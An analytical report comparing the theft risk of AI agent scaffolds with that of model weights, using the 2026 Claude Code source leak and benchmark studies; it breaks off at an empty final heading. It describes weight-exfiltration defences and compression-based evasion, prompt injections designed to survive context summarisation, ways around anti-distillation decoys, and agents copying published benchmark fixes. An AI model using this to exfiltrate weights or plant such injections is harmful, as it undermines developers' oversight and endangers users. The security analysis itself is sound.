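# Security of AI agent scaffolds compared with model weights: when a leaked scaffold becomes a serious capability risk

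## What a scaffold is, and how its theft differs from the theft of weights

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by calling a language model repeatedly and acting on the output. The model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn input text into output text. The rest of the agent is ordinary software, which engineers call a scaffold or a harness. It writes the model's instructions, gives the model tools, runs those tools, keeps a record of the work and determines when to stop. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, treats "scaffold" and "harness" as near-synonyms.

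AI companies guard their weights closely because anyone with a copy can run the model without the company's permission or oversight. Scaffolds can leak too, but it is less obvious how much that matters. A scaffold does nothing without a model, but a good one can improve a model's work. It may do the same for a model the thief downloaded for free.

### One coding task, step by step

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, work through a small job in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose source code is public. A user asks Codex to fix a type error in a Python file called main.py. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same machinery from inside OpenAI, including what passes between the user's computer and the company's servers. Put together, the job runs like this:

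1. The scaffold assembles the input. It combines a system prompt (standing instructions, several hundred lines of them in Codex), definitions of the available tools, a note on permissions and the working folder, and the user's request.
2. The model processes this input and outputs a request to run a shell command that prints main.py. The model cannot open a file. It can only output text that names a tool and the arguments for it.
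3. The scaffold runs the command on the user's machine and adds the file's contents to its record of the session.
4. The scaffold sends the longer record to the model, which locates the fault on line 42 and outputs a patch. The scaffold applies the patch with its own editing tool.
5. The model requests a check. The scaffold runs pytest, a separate testing program that it calls but does not contain, and a long report comes back.
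6. The record is now too long. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can take in at once, and quality tends to fall well before that limit. So the scaffold shortens the record, typically by having the model summarise it, and carries on from the summary.
7. If a test failed, the model now has to output another patch from the shortened record, and the scaffold runs the tests again. The loop ends when the model outputs a reply that contains no tool request.

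Tirmazi and colleagues write the record after step *t* as Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {Rₜ} ∪ Eₜ, where Rₜ is the model's response and Eₜ the tool results. When the record no longer fits in the context window, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter summary. If the summary drops the details of the failed test, the agent may never fix the bug. The agent may also forget that it had found a fix if the summary drops the decision about the patch. Codex sends the server everything it needs with each request, so the continuity of the work depends on the scaffold's record.

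A scaffold's tool list can include tools that are not part of the scaffold. Codex's list can include a shell tool and a planning tool, which are part of Codex, as well as web search, which runs on OpenAI's servers, and any outside services the user has connected. The scaffold holds only an entry naming the web search service, so a thief who copies the scaffold does not get the search engine. Summarising the history can be done by the scaffold or by an external service. Tirmazi and colleagues describe Codex sending the history to the model with a fixed prompt, which a thief could reuse with any model, while Bolin describes a dedicated OpenAI service that returns a shortened, partly encrypted record.

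*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates the model, its guardrails, the harness and the external tools in much the same way. It also notes that every action passes through the harness, which makes the harness a natural place for monitoring and enforcement. However, someone who steals the source code can delete any monitoring it contains.

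### Megabytes against terabytes

The core of a scaffold can be tiny. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints the complete 18-line loop of a research agent called Ark. Barbaste and colleagues count about 100 lines at the core of mini-SWE-agent, a minimal research agent from Princeton and Stanford. Commercial products are far bigger. Anthropic's Claude Code has roughly 500,000 lines or more, and Codex has about 1.1 million lines of Rust. Most of that code handles safety, the user interface, extensions and connections to other programs, and has little to do with finishing tasks.

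The best public comparison for the weights is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers). Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) described it as the largest open-weight model to date, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. That October, Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported the release of Mistral Large 4, which would take up a little under 0.6 terabytes at the same number of bytes per parameter.

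Assuming 40 bytes per line of code, Codex is about 44 megabytes, and Kimi K3 is about 35,000 times larger. The 40-byte figure is rough, but it could be wrong by a factor of three without changing anything that follows.

The size of weights helps defenders, because copying out a huge file generates a lot of traffic, which security systems can notice and block. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, from May 2025, announced controls on the bandwidth leaving the computing environments where its weights reside. Suppose, for illustration, that a data centre limits outgoing traffic to 10 gigabytes a day. Copying out Kimi K3's weights would take 156 days, even if the thief had the whole allowance, while copying out a scaffold the size of Codex would take about six minutes.

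Other defences also rely on the large size of weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's outgoing replies for hidden data, and estimates that this would stretch a two-day theft to more than a year. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed model-written answers to about 3% of their original size by first having a model rewrite them more briefly. Reducing legitimate traffic this way would let an operator set a tighter upload limit. Thieves can also compress the weights, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns, but that paper still counts upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences. Even compressed a hundredfold, Kimi K3 would take up about 16 gigabytes, more than 300 times the size of Codex.

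Limiting how much data can leave a protected environment does not help with a scaffold. A limit tight enough to stop a 44-megabyte scaffold would also stop ordinary work, and the scaffold is often outside that environment anyway, on engineers' laptops or inside a product on customers' machines. Claude Code's source circulated publicly after an exposure in March 2026. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) had already noted the same weakness in another small asset, a model's architecture, which can be sent over a network or memorised by an engineer. This was one of its reasons for concentrating on weights, which looked easier to defend.

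### RAND's account of techniques as things to steal

In July 2026, RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026). The paper uses "algorithmic insights" to mean new methods and practical design knowledge that make AI systems markedly better, for instance cheaper to run, more capable or easier to deploy. Most of the obvious examples concern training, but the definition explicitly includes "scaffolding and harnesses" among the methods that improve a model's output after training. The definition covers both the idea and the working code.

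RAND's definition of an insight excludes weights and raw datasets. It also excludes public knowledge, unless a company has packaged it into a proprietary implementation. That exception matters for scaffolds because, although the loop described above is public knowledge, one company's tuned version of it, with its own prompts, tool descriptions and rules for shortening the record, can still be an insight.

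The report rests on expert judgement, gathered through a workshop with twenty participants in May 2025, follow-up interviews and a literature scan. It does not estimate the damage from any particular theft. It is useful here as a checklist of six properties. Four affect how easily a technique leaks (size, access, medium and observability), and two affect how valuable the technique is to whoever obtains it (transferability and shelf life).

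RAND's general rule is that small, simple techniques are harder to protect, since one person can memorise them. The rule is hard to apply to scaffolds because a million lines of Rust are too much to memorise, but the part that makes an agent better at its task may be a paragraph of instructions or a rule about when to rerun the tests. An engineer could explain either in a short conversation.

A company can limit direct access to weights to a small number of people. Most uses of weights do not require the ability to read out the whole file, as RAND's 2024 report observes, so the company can put them behind interfaces that resist copying. Access to a scaffold is harder to limit because the engineers who improve it have to read and change it. If the company sells the agent as a program that runs on the customer's computer, every customer also receives some form of the scaffold.

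A scaffold is also hard to protect because whole or partial copies sit in code repositories, on laptops, in design documents and in messages between colleagues. Running it can expose parts of it too. Codex sends its instructions and tool definitions with its requests to the model, so whoever operates the receiving server has those parts. Similarly, a company that builds its scaffold around another firm's model gives that firm its prompts.

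Observability, meaning how easily outsiders can infer a technique from the system's behaviour, depends heavily on whether the scaffold is on sale. Users of a coding agent can watch it plan, search and run tests. When Barbaste and colleagues compared source code from April and July 2026, they found that Codex had adopted Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks (points where users attach their own commands) word for word, and that a rival open-source agent, OpenHands, could read Claude Code's plugin format. These are outward-facing conventions, the easiest parts to copy, so the finding is little evidence that outsiders can infer hidden rules for retrying or summarising. Outsiders can observe much less of a scaffold that a company uses only internally.

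Transferability is how well the technique works with other models, hardware or tasks. It is often easy to run a scaffold with a different model. Codex can send its requests to any server that implements the same interface, and seven of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined support models from multiple providers. But the scaffold may not work as well with the new model. Codex includes instructions written for particular models, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that developers reportedly optimise some models, including Claude, for specific scaffolds during training. If a scaffold and its model are closely matched, a thief using a different model may get only part of the benefit.

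Finally, a stolen technique has a shelf life, the time for which it stays more useful than what others have found or built. This can end because the field moves on or because someone else makes the same discovery. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* observes that scaffold code changes much faster than developers retrain models, and Barbaste and colleagues had to substantially revise three of their observations after a single quarter. Any one version of a scaffold therefore probably ages fast, but an idea inside it may last longer, since a codebase can change every week and keep the same useful technique for years. RAND's range for the shelf life of techniques in general is weeks to years, which is too wide to determine the shelf life of any given scaffold.

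### What the thief gains

According to RAND, stolen weights give "immediate, deployable capability". The thief needs the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The thief can then use the model without further research, restrictions or monitoring. Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of how quickly a model can be deployed once its weights are available. On the day Moonshot released them, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. A thief would have a harder time, because those providers also had the technical report and supporting infrastructure that Moonshot published.

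A stolen technique gives its recipient what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage". The recipient can apply it to successive generations of models and adapt it to different equipment. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the method before publication would have gained no model, but could have improved every language model they later trained. But a training recipe is of little use to someone without computing power, data and skilled engineers, although that person might sell it to someone who has them.

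A scaffold fits this contrast imperfectly. It counts as a technique, but it is also finished software that needs no training run. The thief has to supply a model, but can rent or download one. A scaffold is therefore closer to stolen weights than a training recipe is in how quickly a thief can use it. The theft does not provide a stronger model, because a scaffold can only draw out what the available model is able to do. If the thief rents the model, its provider can monitor the use and cut it off, but no provider has that control over a downloaded model.

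RAND warns that fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting are relatively cheap and simple to apply, so they could let small teams, or even individuals, make publicly available models more capable without the resources to train their own. The warning matters more as public models improve. In July 2026, Kimi K3 ranked third in overall intelligence in tests by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua.

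Still, RAND presents the warning as a possibility and gives no measurements. The warning also concerns the spread of such techniques in general, much of which has already happened. A small team can already download Codex or write its own hundred-line agent. A leaked scaffold adds to the danger only by what it lets a thief do beyond what the best scaffold they could already obtain allows. This difference is the scaffold's marginal uplift, and it has to be estimated for a particular thief.

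## Listing what a leak exposes, with the Claude Code leak as the example

An estimate of marginal uplift must start with a list of what the thief now holds. It has to list the parts of the scaffold separately, because they differ in who can use them and in how much outsiders could already see.

Barbaste and colleagues divide a coding scaffold into seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, the memory, the safety controls, the coordination of sub-agents (extra agents that take on part of a job) and the points where users can add features of their own. Their map describes how an agent works, so it leaves out some things that matter after a leak. An inventory for security purposes might look like this:

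- Prompts: the standing instructions, plus the text that tells the model how to summarise a session or delegate a task.
- Control logic: the rules for when to call the model, when to retry, what to drop from the record and when to stop.
- Tool definitions: the name, description and arguments of each tool. The code that does the tool's work may be in the scaffold or on somebody else's server.
- Safety checks: the rules for what the agent may do without asking. A thief who wants to run the agent can delete them. An attacker who wants to harm the agent's other users will read them closely.
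- Credentials: passwords and access keys that engineers have left in the code. The developer can cancel these, which is not true of anything else on the list.
- Unreleased features, which may be finished code behind a switch.
- Server-side functions: whatever the scaffold calls on the developer's own machines. The leaked code shows that they exist and how to address them, but does not contain them.

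The list should have a separate entry for credentials because they turn up so often. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that the security company GitGuardian found 24,008 credentials in public configuration files for connecting agents to outside tools, and confirmed that 2,117 still worked.

### How Claude Code's source got out

Claude Code runs on the customer's own computer. Anthropic distributes it through npm, a public registry from which developers download software. The source consists of some 1,900 files of TypeScript, a programming language, with meaningful names and explanatory comments. Before a release, a program called a bundler merges and compresses these files into code that is hard for people to read. The bundler can also produce a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code back to the original.

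On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with its source map included. According to *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, an analysis by the security company Trend Micro, this happened because the bundler produced full source maps by default and the list of files to exclude from the package did not cover them. The map was 59.8 MB and exposed about 512,000 lines of code. Trend Micro reports that the map contained the source text itself, while Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that it pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. In both accounts, anyone who downloaded the package could get the source.

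A release error, not a break-in, caused the leak. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said that the release process had a few manual steps, that the team had got one of them wrong, and that it had already automated more of the process (Business Standard, *Claude Code leak*, 2026). Roy Paz, an outside security researcher, suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards (Nolan, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, 2026). Anthropic denied this. It was the second such accident, after an early version of Claude Code exposed its source in February 2025. The research firm Gartner noted that standard commercial security tools catch stray source maps, so a routine automated check would probably have prevented the leak.

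### Copies, takedowns and rewrites

Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, announced the discovery on X by about 4:23 UTC that morning. Within hours, people had put copies on GitHub, the main code-sharing site. The Hacker News (2026) counted more than 82,000 forks, which are linked copies that GitHub users make of a project. *Inside Claude Code*, a newsletter article, puts the figure at over 40,000 by the time Anthropic withdrew the package. GitHub later described a network of about 8,100 repositories (project folders). These counts are inconsistent, and none of them measures how many people used the code.

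Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day, calling it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It withdrew version 2.1.88 and sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law under which websites take down infringing material at the owner's request. The notice named a repository connected to Anthropic's own public Claude Code project, and GitHub disabled the whole network of 8,100 repositories. This affected people who had copied only what Anthropic had published on purpose. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that one developer's disabled fork held no leaked code, only a small edit of his own. Anthropic then retracted most of the notice, leaving one repository and 96 forks, according to PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*.

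Under the policy in GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process*, copyright owners must investigate and name each fork they want removed, so narrow notices take more work with every new copy. A notice to GitHub also doesn't remove copies on other sites or on people's own computers.

Rewrites made the takedowns even less useful. Programmers quickly used AI tools to translate Claude Code's functions into other programming languages. The best known result is Claw Code, which heise online's *Claude Code Leak* attributes to a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, working with OpenAI's Codex. Claw Code drew around 100,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) within days. Copyright covers the text of a program and not the ideas in it, so a rewrite is legally safer than a copy.

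It is debatable how much safer Claw Code is legally. Its author, posting as instructkr, called it a "clean-room" rewrite, which normally means the programmers never saw the original. But the same post describes a session that ran "from reading the original harness structure to producing a working Python tree". Anthropic's legal position also has a weak point, because the company has disclosed that AI wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and American copyright law requires a human author.

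A court might eventually settle these questions, but by then the design would be widely known. IANS's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Leak Exposes Safety Gaps, Offers a Playbook for Rivals* (2026) concluded within a week that the takedowns had failed, because rewrites and ports (versions for other languages or systems) kept the architecture public. A developer deciding how well to protect a scaffold should assume that a public leak is permanent.

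### What stayed on Anthropic's side

The leak did not include the weights of any Claude model, so anyone who copied Claude Code still needed a model to run it with. The rewrites also need a model. The instructions for UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, a later version of the project, call for an access key from Anthropic, OpenAI or another provider.

The leak also did not expose the code that runs on Anthropic's servers. For example, an unreleased feature called Ultraplan sends demanding planning tasks to the cloud. The leaked files contain only the part that runs on the user's machine, so a copier would have to build the server part. But the code that calls a server still reveals something about it. Paz told Nolan that he worried less about direct access to the models than about details of internal interfaces and processes, which might help a sophisticated attacker work around safeguards.

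Anthropic said the release exposed no customer data or credentials, and that statement is the main evidence that it didn't. The statement is fairly good evidence here because thousands of strangers combed through the code, and a working key would have made news. After a quiet theft, the public wouldn't be examining the code, so the developer would have to do the search.

### How much the readable source added

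Every Claude Code user already had the program in compressed form. Compression shortens variable names but leaves text strings unchanged, so anyone could already extract them from the client, as VentureBeat points out. Those strings include most of what people mean by "the prompts". According to Axios, outside developers had also reverse-engineered the client, and Anthropic had responded with a takedown notice.

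| Part | What the leak exposed | What users already had |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The full text | Much the same text, extractable from the client |
| Control logic | A 46,000-line engine that manages the record and runs the tools | The same logic, hard to read |
| Tool definitions | More than 40 tools, each with its own permission rules | Readable descriptions, with code that was hard to read |
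| Safety checks | About 2,500 lines that apply 23 checks to each shell command, with engineers' comments | The checks without the comments |
| Credentials | None, according to Anthropic | None |
| Unreleased features | 44 switches and code for features behind them | Only what the bundler had not removed |
| Server-side functions | Names and interfaces | Some of the same, from the client's network traffic |

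The leak mostly saved time for anyone studying the control logic. A patient engineer could have worked out from the compressed client how Claude Code shortens its record, and a good coding model could have done much of the work. VentureBeat takes a similar view of attackers, who no longer needed to do that research once they had the readable source.

The leak also exposed code comments, which bundlers normally strip out. Some comments in Claude Code's safety checks warned other engineers about known gaps and about patterns that attackers had previously been able to exploit. Nobody could have recovered the wording of these warnings from the compressed client.

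The unreleased features were the largest real addition. *Inside Claude Code* explains that several of them sit behind switches that are off in the published build, and VentureBeat notes that the bundler removes at least one internal module from the version customers receive. The source map therefore exposed code that customers had never had in any form. The unreleased features included Kairos, an agent that would run permanently in the background, and a companion system that tidies the agent's memory while the user is away. Axios also judged the roadmap to be the new part. Its value as a roadmap is uncertain, because Cherny said that most such experiments never ship and that Anthropic was "on the fence" about Kairos.

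### What rivals learned

The leak showed competitors in detail how a successful product works, including how Claude Code keeps a long session within the context window. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the program first trims old tool outputs, then writes a structured summary as the session nears the limit. If that is not enough, it compresses the entire conversation and restores the material most likely to matter: active plans, relevant skills (saved instructions for particular kinds of task) and recently opened files, up to 5,000 tokens (word fragments) per file. Rereading open files after a summary makes an agent less likely to lose track of a half-finished repair. A competitor could adopt this method in an afternoon without copying any code.

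Outsiders such as Barbaste and colleagues have learned from the leak. An earlier study of scaffold source code had excluded Claude Code because Anthropic did not publish it, but Barbaste and colleagues could analyze it using the March snapshot. They found, for instance, that Claude Code runs tools one at a time by default, but runs several at once if an engineer has marked them as safe to combine, as with file-reading tools. Running tools at the same time makes an agent faster, but it may not make the agent more capable.

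It is harder to show that a competitor's product improved because of the leak. Codex uses hook vocabulary borrowed from Claude Code, but OpenAI's engineers could have found those terms in the ordinary documentation.

Besides the scaffold, the files contained the names of models that Anthropic had not announced and a note that one version of a model called Capybara made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. Engineers leave notes like this in whatever code they are working on, so an inventory of a leak should include what the code discloses about the developer's other assets.

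### Exposed safety checks

Claude Code's safety checks are meant to protect the person running it by stopping the agent from carrying out harmful commands, including ones an attacker has hidden in a file or web page the agent reads. According to The Hacker News, the AI security company Straiker warned that attackers could now study how text moves through Claude Code's memory and write hidden instructions that remain after Claude Code summarises that memory. The security firm Tanium made a similar point about attackers learning how the guardrails work.

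These warnings come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. They are plausible, especially given the comments about known gaps, but neither The Hacker News nor VentureBeat reports a victim. Anyone can read Codex's checks, and people still use it. Claude Code was unusual because its checks became readable overnight, before Anthropic had prepared them for that kind of scrutiny.

The leak also exposed a mechanism that protected Anthropic. Claude Code could insert fake tool definitions into its requests to spoil the data for any competitor who tried to train a model on its traffic. Once the code was public, outsiders described ways around this. Unlike a well-built permission check, this type of defence depends on secrecy.

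Both harms affect the people who run or sell Claude Code, but neither improves a thief's own agent, so anyone rating a leak should list them separately from marginal uplift.

### Malware sold as the leaked code

The best-documented harm came from criminals who exploited the publicity around the leak and, according to Trend Micro's analysis, did not need the source code. Within 24 hours of the leak, fake repositories were offering "leaked Claude Code" downloads that installed one program that stole passwords and another that routed internet traffic through the victim's machine. Trend Micro found 104 repositories with related keywords from the week after the leak and confirmed that two of them distributed malware. The operation had been running since February under the names of more than 25 other software brands.

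Two other scares from that week should not be counted as harms from the leak. Someone registered five npm packages with the same names as Anthropic's internal ones, which looked like preparation for an attack on people trying to build the leaked code. The Hacker News later reported that Anthropic had apparently reserved the names itself to keep attackers from using them. A malicious version of axios, a popular networking library, also reached some people who installed Claude Code the night of the leak, but that attack had begun before the leak and was unrelated to it.

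### No measured gain in another agent

None of this coverage includes a test of whether the leaked code made another agent more capable, and no such test seems to have appeared elsewhere. It would not be hard to add Claude Code's way of managing memory to an open-source agent and compare the modified agent with the original on the same tasks, using the same model. Barbaste and colleagues had the source and could have tried this, but their study deliberately compares designs, not performance.

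Nobody has yet measured how much capability others gained from the leak, but there are reasons to expect the gain to be small. Several rival scaffolds were already open, and the reported scores of a hundred-line agent are in the same range as those of far larger ones. Paul Price, a security specialist quoted by Live in the Future, called the leak "more embarrassing than detrimental", since it exposed the harness and not the weights. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded a violation of intellectual property and no physical harm. Its AI-generated entry, OECD's *Anthropic Faces Security Scrutiny After Claude Code and Mythos AI Leaks* (2026), dates from the days around the leak, so it could not have captured slower effects.

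### Why a more dangerous scaffold could be different

Suppose a company builds a scaffold for finding and exploiting software flaws, uses it only for internal testing, and then has it stolen. Claude Code is a poor precedent for this case, mainly because it was already on sale. Its prompts were readable, every customer could observe its behaviour, and good substitutes were free, so the marginal uplift from the leak was bound to be limited. For the internal scaffold, the right-hand column of the table above would be empty, and everything the thief found would be new to outsiders unless they had developed it independently.

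A scaffold for specialised dangerous work might be much smaller than Claude Code and consist largely of expert procedure, such as which approach to try first, how to tell a promising lead from a dead end, and how to check that a result is real. A few pages of this could help a thief without that expertise more than half a million lines of code from a coding product. They could also help very little if current models can already supply the procedure, or if the scaffold relies on tools that the thief cannot access.

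Finally, the Claude Code leak was public. Anthropic knew within hours, defenders could read the same files as attackers, and every competitor learned the same things at once. A spy who copies an internal scaffold has no reason to post it on GitHub. The developer might never find out, and the thief could keep the advantage until others caught up. The harm from such a theft would not show up in star counts or press reports, so the absence of visible damage after March 2026 is weak evidence about how much harm it would do.

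## Measuring how much the scaffold adds to its own model

Several groups have measured how much scaffolds change a model's performance, and a developer can run the same test before anything leaks. The developer runs a model on a set of tasks in a simple or default scaffold, called the base scaffold, then runs the same model on the same tasks, with the same token budget, in the scaffold it is assessing. The scaffold's gain over that base is the difference in success rate, in percentage points.

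The developer also has to repeat each run with nothing changed, because models choose their words partly at random and an agent that fixes a bug once may fail the next time. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared such reruns with changes to the scaffold or model on 45 hard coding tasks. An unchanged rerun flipped the outcome (from pass to fail or the reverse) of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the scaffold also flipped 13%, while changing the model flipped 26%.

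With that much noise, small test sets can't reliably measure how much a scaffold adds. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. A developer who privately tests a dangerous skill on only a few dozen tasks could easily miss a ten-point gain or report one that isn't there.

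Web access, the connection to the benchmark and the token budget can also distort the comparison. In Liu and Han's early runs the agents had web access, and in 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access. They also cite an earlier comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found up to a fortyfold difference between scaffolds in tokens per solved task, although pass rates for the same model differed by only 0 to 8 points. A tight token budget would cut off the scaffold that uses more tokens before it finished.

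### Splitting a score into its parts

Testing one model in two scaffolds can't show whether the better scaffold is good in general or merely suits that model. To find out, a tester has to run several models in every scaffold, several times each. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, split the resulting scores like this:

score(m, h, s) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h) + ε(m, h, s)

Here m is the model, h the scaffold, s the run and μ the average of all scores. The model effect α is how far a model's average lies from μ, and the scaffold effect β is how far a scaffold's average lies from μ. The interaction γ is how far a pairing's average lies from what those averages predict, and ε is the noise between reruns.

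Suppose two models each run twice in two scaffolds. These numbers are invented, and each is the average of two runs that landed two points either side of it:

| | Plain scaffold | Elaborate scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Model B | 60% | 62% | 61% |
| Average | 50% | 56% | 53% |

The model effects are −8 and +8, and the scaffold effects are −3 and +3. From these averages, model A in the elaborate scaffold should score 53 − 8 + 3 = 48. It scores 50, so the interaction is +2.

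To compare the parts, Wang and colleagues square each one and add up the squares over all the runs. In the example this gives 512 for the model, 72 for the scaffold, 32 for the interaction and 32 for noise, for a total of 648. Their "harness share", or scaffold share, is the sum of the scaffold and interaction parts divided by the total, which here is (72 + 32) / 648, or 16%.

If model B instead scored 66% in the plain scaffold and 56% in the elaborate one, the two scaffolds would have the same average, so the scaffold effect would be zero. Model A would still gain ten points from the elaborate scaffold, but model B would lose ten. The scaffold share would rise to 27%, all of it interaction. Comparing only the averages would therefore hide the elaborate scaffold's value to anyone who has model A.

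Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and rerun noise for 18%. The scaffold and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variation overall, but 40% on questions about patient histories too long to fit in the context window. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares effects across many benchmarks and finds that the gap between the best and worst model is 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold.

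These figures support the usual view that the model matters more than the scaffold, but they are a poor guide to the severity of a leak because they depend on which models the testers chose. Leaving out the weakest models will usually raise the share attributed to scaffolds, even though no scaffold has improved. Someone rating a leak needs to know how many points the scaffold adds to a particular model's score on a particular kind of task.

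### Finished products that barely differ

METR, an independent evaluator of AI agents, estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which its success rate falls to 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR usually runs models in two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is little more than the basic agent loop. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions, other copies rate them, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one.

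Some readers suspected that ReAct and Triframe held the models back, since Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR tested this by comparing the scaffolds on many random resamples of its results (bootstrapping). With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. If anything, Codex was probably a little worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

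METR raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million in case the original limit had been too low, but the time horizon barely changed. Two other doubts remain. METR thought its connections to the two products were still rough and that better prompting might help moderately. The products are also designed for a person to check in from time to time, and nobody did. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. A thief who wants an agent to work unattended would have the same problem.

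Liu and Han's experiment is newer and larger. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, another open-source coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub. No scaffold was consistently best. They compared each pair of scaffolds on four models using the larger set of 445 tasks, and in eight of the twelve comparisons the data ruled out a gap of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

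That last result matters for the Claude Code leak because, on this kind of work, models solved almost no more tasks in Claude Code than in a far smaller scaffold. Even Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's own model, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, it did about 2 points better in Claude Code, but it passed over 93% of the tasks in every scaffold, which leaves little room for improvement.

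The scaffolds did differ in cost. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of standing instructions and tool definitions with every request, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. With one Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest. With Opus 5.5, the difference was 8%.

### Cases with large gains

The best-known large gain comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post from the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, describes what happened when the researcher Nicholas Carlini replaced the team's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, with one that used Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 78%. The team then compared the scaffolds on other Anthropic models:

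| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |

The average gain is about 15 points, but Opus 4.5 gained 36 and Opus 4.1 got worse, so how much the scaffold helps depends strongly on the model. Rerun noise is very unlikely to explain a 36-point jump. Extra spending doesn't explain it either, since the Opus 4.5 runs cost $87 in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent, according to the leaderboard's pages *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

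The team later raised the Claude Code score to 95%, mostly by crediting answers that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected. These grading corrections were unrelated to the scaffold, so the relevant gain is from 42% to 78%.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) reports a large gain from changing only how one scaffold manages a small context window. In the control version, the model saw the whole record at every step, and the run stopped when the record no longer fit in the window. The changed version shortened older tool results as the window filled, kept the newest four in full, and told the model to try something else when it kept repeating a failed command. With a 20,480-token window, Qwen3.6, a small open-weight model, solved 43 of 169 coding tasks in the control version and 72 in the changed one.

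The gain shrank as the window grew. At 43,008 tokens the control scored 76 and the changed version 87, and at 262,144 they scored 102 and 101. Lewis ran each task only once per version, so there is no direct measure of how much scores vary between runs, but the 29-task difference is too large and one-sided to be luck. The changed version also used about twice as many prompt tokens, mainly because it kept working after the control had stopped.

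In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested three scaffolds on five models, using general-assistant questions that require web searches and file reading. The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software defect, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Some of the gap may also come from the tools, because the simplest scaffold used a web browser while the other two used a search service. For GPT-5.5, the gaps were only 4 to 6 points.

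There is less evidence on hacking tasks, which matter most for misuse. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) reports results for a single model on 33 security challenges. The best single scaffold solved 15. Four scaffolds solved 17 between them, and a system in which different scaffolds shared their findings solved 19. Solving four more challenges than the best single scaffold is a useful gain, but running several scaffolds also gives the model several tries. A difference of four tasks out of 33 is also small enough that Liu and Han would want a rerun.

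### Why the gains differ so much

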